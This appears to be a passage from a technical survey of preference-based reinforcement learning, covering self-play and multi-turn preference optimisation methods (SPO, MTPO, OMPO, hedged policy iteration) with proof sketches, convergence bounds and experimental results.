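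Suppose A is the text "aa", B is "ab", and C is any text that starts with b. Let ν choose each token with probability 0.5, so it produces A with probability 0.25, B with probability 0.25, and C with probability 0.5. Against ν, A wins with probability 0.4875, B with 0.5875, and C with 0.4625. A challenger that always writes "ab" raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.5375 with the first token. This is the average of the chances for A and B, since ν follows an a with either token equally often. The second token raises the chance to 0.5875. The two advantages, 0.0375 and 0.05, add up to the challenger's margin of 0.0875 over 0.5.

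These advantages are valid only against ν, because a different opponent changes the reward. A proof must therefore hold the opponent fixed whenever it applies the lemma.

### Self-play over histories

In self-play preference optimisation (SPO), the method of Swamy and colleagues, the learner plays round t against its own current policy πₜ. It computes Q-values for the probability of beating πₜ and takes an exponential-weights step, as in policy optimisation against a learned reward. After T rounds it returns the mixture π̂, which picks one of π₁, …, π_T at random for each trajectory. The gap of π̂ follows in four steps.

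1. For any challenger π, the margin M(π, π̂) is the average of M(π, πₜ) over the rounds.
2. The lemma writes each M(π, πₜ) as a sum of advantages over πₜ, averaged over the states that π visits.
3. As with a learned reward, exponential weights limit the sum over rounds at each state to √(T ln A/2) for A actions, even though the opponent now changes the payoffs every round.
4. Adding up the H steps and dividing by T gives gap(π̂) ≤ H√(ln A/(2T)).

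This equals the earlier bound on the optimisation error for a fixed reward that totals at most 1. Swamy and colleagues state their bound as 8H√(ln A/T), using a scale from −1 to 1 and adding both players' shortfalls. Converted to the gap used here, their bound is 2H√(ln A/T), which requires eight times as many updates to guarantee the same gap.

Earlier methods trained two policies against each other, which takes more memory and is often unstable. SPO needs only one, because the game is symmetric.

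The "states" in this proof have to be complete histories because people may judge a trajectory by anything that happened in it, so its chance of winning need not be a sum of rewards over steps. Text states already meet this requirement because they contain every earlier token. But a robot with 10 states and 5 actions has about 2 · 10¹⁶ possible histories by step 10, and the algorithm keeps a separate distribution for each. The theorem does not cover the version Swamy and colleagues use in their experiments, where neural policies see only the current state and each trajectory's win rate is spread evenly over its steps.

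The guarantee is also weaker than a bound on regret to an optimum. In the three-response example, policies that always give A, B or C have gaps of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.25, but an even mixture of them has a gap of only 0.033. A learner could therefore cycle through beatable policies and still end with a good mixture. With a fixed reward and exact values, the final policy was at least as good as the mixture, but here it may be much worse. Swamy and colleagues saw this kind of cycling when they trained a simulated four-legged robot on cyclic preferences about its final position, which moved in full circles over the course of training.

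Swamy and colleagues prove a faster rate, of order N log T/(ΔT) for N policies, when one policy beats every other by at least Δ and no other pair has a margin above Δ. The proof treats each policy as a single action and doesn't use the lemma. For text, N is at least the number of possible responses, so the bound is of little use.

On problems with three options, SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly, while the policy trained on a reward model usually settled on a single option. Training on a reward model worked better in some control tasks with randomly flipped labels, probably because fitting a model averages out noise.

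The bound for SPO is stated in terms of updates and assumes exact win probabilities, so it can't be used to work out how many comparisons people must make. Wang and colleagues, whose interface turns comparisons into rewards, also study general preferences when the learner doesn't know the transitions in advance. They reduce the problem to a game between two players. If preferences depend only on the final state, each player can run an existing algorithm for tasks whose rewards change adversarially between episodes. For preferences over whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues adapt an optimistic maximum-likelihood method.

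### A KL penalty makes the final policy converge

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) study conversations in which people compare only the finished dialogues. They do this because a single turn can be hard to judge. For example, until the user replies, a chatbot that asks for more details may look less helpful than one that answers at once.

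They add a KL penalty for each player, which gives the regularised preference

P_β(π ≻ ν) = P(π ≻ ν) − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(ν‖π_ref),

where P is the probability of winning and the divergences are between distributions of whole conversations. This game has a unique equilibrium, π*.

The value Q^(π,ν)(s, a) is the chance that a conversation in state s beats one from ν if the next reply is a and π chooses the rest, minus the penalties π has yet to incur. The conversation from ν starts from the beginning, not from s, so a good reply must do well even against conversations that never pass through s. This definition also makes the chance of winning a fixed function of the final state, so the usual proof of the lemma works.

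The resulting *regularised value difference lemma* for any three policies is

P_β(π ≻ ν) − P_β(π′ ≻ ν) = Σₕ E[Σₐ (π(a|s) − π′(a|s)) · Q^(π,ν)(s, a) + β KL(π′‖π_ref) − β KL(π‖π_ref)],

with s from dₕ^π′ and the divergences on the right taken at s. For a fixed ν, this is the performance difference lemma with a KL penalty, before either policy is assumed optimal.

Their algorithm, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), updates every state by

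πₜ₊₁(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s)^(βαₜ) · πₜ(a|s)^(1−βαₜ) · exp(αₜ Qₜ(s, a)), with αₜ = 2/(β(t + 2)),

where Qₜ uses πₜ as both player and opponent. The proof tracks how far πₜ is from the equilibrium.

1. At each state, one update multiplies KL(π*‖πₜ) by at most 1 − βαₜ. It also adds an error of order αₜ²B², where B bounds the size of the Q-values, and αₜ times the regularised advantage of πₜ over π* at that state.
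2. Averaged over the states that π* visits and added up over steps, the local divergences give the divergence between whole conversations.
3. By the lemma, the advantages sum to P_β(πₜ ≻ πₜ) − P_β(π* ≻ πₜ). The first probability is ½ and the second is at least ½, because no policy beats the equilibrium. The sum is therefore at most zero, and the proof can drop it.
4. The remaining recursion gives KL(π*‖πₜ) ≤ 32HB²/(β²(t + 1)).

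This bound applies to the current policy, so the learner does not have to keep a mixture of past policies. A divergence of K changes any win probability by at most √(K/2), so win probabilities approach their equilibrium values at a rate of 1/√t.

The constants in the bound are large. B can be of order βH ln(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive probability of any reply under π_ref, and the bound is then of order H³ ln²(1/p_min)/t. In a conversation of 10 turns with 100-token replies, ln(1/p_min) is at least 1,082 if every reply is possible. Ignoring constant factors, getting within 0.1 of the equilibrium win probabilities would then take about 60 billion updates.

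The equilibrium also depends on the penalty. A challenger π can win against π* with probability up to ½ + β KL(π‖π_ref), so when the penalty weight β is large, this bound is useful mainly for challengers near the reference policy. For one-step problems with a KL penalty, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* also covers general preferences.

Shani and colleagues tested their approach on simulated lessons between a teacher and a student. A Gemini model supplied the preferences and served as judge. It preferred a variant of MTPO to multi-turn RLHF with a reward model in 71% of comparisons for 770-million-parameter models and 86% for 3-billion-parameter models. In a car-selling task where the true reward was the sale price, MTPO did about as well as training directly on the price. The implementation leaves out the term that keeps πₜ₊₁ close to πₜ, so these results do not test the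 convergence theorem.

### A faster rate without the lemma

*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people compare the two conversations after every step, so a player can win up to H times. It extends Kakade and Langford's lemma to Q-values that depend on both players' states and actions. Averaging over the opponent's states and actions turns these into ordinary Q-values, and exponential weights then need 16H⁴ ln(1/p_min)/ε² updates, where p_min is again the smallest probability under the reference policy and ε is the gap in the expected number of wins.

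The second algorithm, OMPO, avoids the lemma by optimising occupancies directly instead of breaking the gap into advantages. It can do this because the expected number of wins is linear in each player's occupancy. Each update uses twice the current payoffs minus the previous ones as a prediction of the next payoffs. The prediction is accurate because the opponent is the learner's own policy, which changes slowly, and the number of updates grows only as 1/ε.

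For 10 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000, a uniform reference policy and ε = 1, the lemma-based bound is about 1.7 million updates and OMPO's is about 15,000. In small random gridworlds with exact values, OMPO reached a very low gap after 100 updates, while the lemma-based algorithm needed 2,000. The difference nearly disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter language model. On a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, the two algorithms raised the model's average score from 6.22 out of 10 to 6.78 and 6.73.

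### Tasks that never end

Colaço Carr and colleagues consider tasks with no final step, such as a robot that has to keep walking. People compare single state-action pairs, and M((s, a), (s′, a′)) denotes the margin between two pairs. Let d^π(s, a) now be the long-run share of time that π spends on (s, a). The average margin M(π, ν) is the expected margin between a pair drawn from d^π and one drawn independently from d^ν.

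The reward of a pair against ν is its expected margin over a random pair from ν:

c_ν(s, a) = Σ₍ₛ′,ₐ′₎ d^ν(s′, a′) · M((s, a), (s′, a′)).

Let V^ν(s) be the expected sum of these rewards over all future steps when ν acts from s, and let Q^ν(s, a) be the same sum with a as the first action. The total can be finite without a discount factor, because c_ν averages to zero over the pairs that ν visits. The *lemma for average preference margins* is

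M(π, ν) = Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ d^π(s, a) · [Q^ν(s, a) − V^ν(s)].

To prove it, we write Q^ν as c_ν plus the expected value of V^ν at the next state. In the long run, the next state under π has the same distribution as the current one, so the two averages of V^ν cancel and leave the average of c_ν, which is M(π, ν). This is Cao's formula for average rewards with c_ν as the reward.

The lemma relies on the task being *unichain* and *aperiodic*. Unichain means that under every fixed deterministic policy, the process ends up in a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. Aperiodic means that its returns to a state are not restricted to multiples of some fixed interval longer than one step.

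Without the unichain condition, long-run behaviour can depend on the starting state. Suppose a robot starts in one of two closed rooms with equal probability, and people always prefer the left room. The reward is then ¼ at every step in the left room and −¼ in the right one, so the value is plus infinity in the left room and minus infinity in the right, and the lemma has no meaning.

A process that alternates between two states violates the aperiodicity condition. If people always prefer the first state, the rewards are ¼, −¼, ¼, and so on, so their running total alternates between ¼ and 0 and never converges. This failure is easier to repair, because averaging the running totals gives a value of 1/8 with which the proof still works. Colaço Carr and colleagues note that a small probability of restarting from every state guarantees both conditions but changes the task slightly.

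Their algorithm, hedged policy iteration, runs exponential weights on Q^πₖ at each state in round k. By the lemma, the gap after K rounds is at most

4 M_max τ √(ln A/K),

where M_max is the largest margin and τ measures how slowly policies settle into their long-run behaviour. Here τ replaces the horizon. For 5 actions, M_max = ½ and τ = 100, a gap of 0.1 takes about 6.4 million rounds. The algorithm returns one policy whose long-run occupancy is the average over all rounds, so it does not have to draw a policy at random.

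Unlike SPO, this method does not need histories. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that in a unichain task, some policy that depends only on the current state does as well as any that depends on the history. They also show that a linear program with |S||A| + |S| + 1 variables finds such a policy exactly, without using the lemma. However, the preferences must concern single state-action pairs, so a preference about a whole trajectory, such as never visiting the same place twice, can be expressed only if the state records the relevant history. The theory also requires a finite number of states, which excludes conversations of unlimited length whose state contains every earlier message.

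In experiments on 11 standard robot-control tasks of up to 2,048 steps, a version of hedged policy iteration with PPO-style clipping learned faster than SPO on seven tasks and slower on one. It also learned faster on both tasks with cyclic preferences. Part of this advantage comes from more detailed feedback, since it receives a preference signal at every step while SPO receives one per trajectory. When Colaço Carr and colleagues averaged the signal over longer stretches, performance fell in most tasks.
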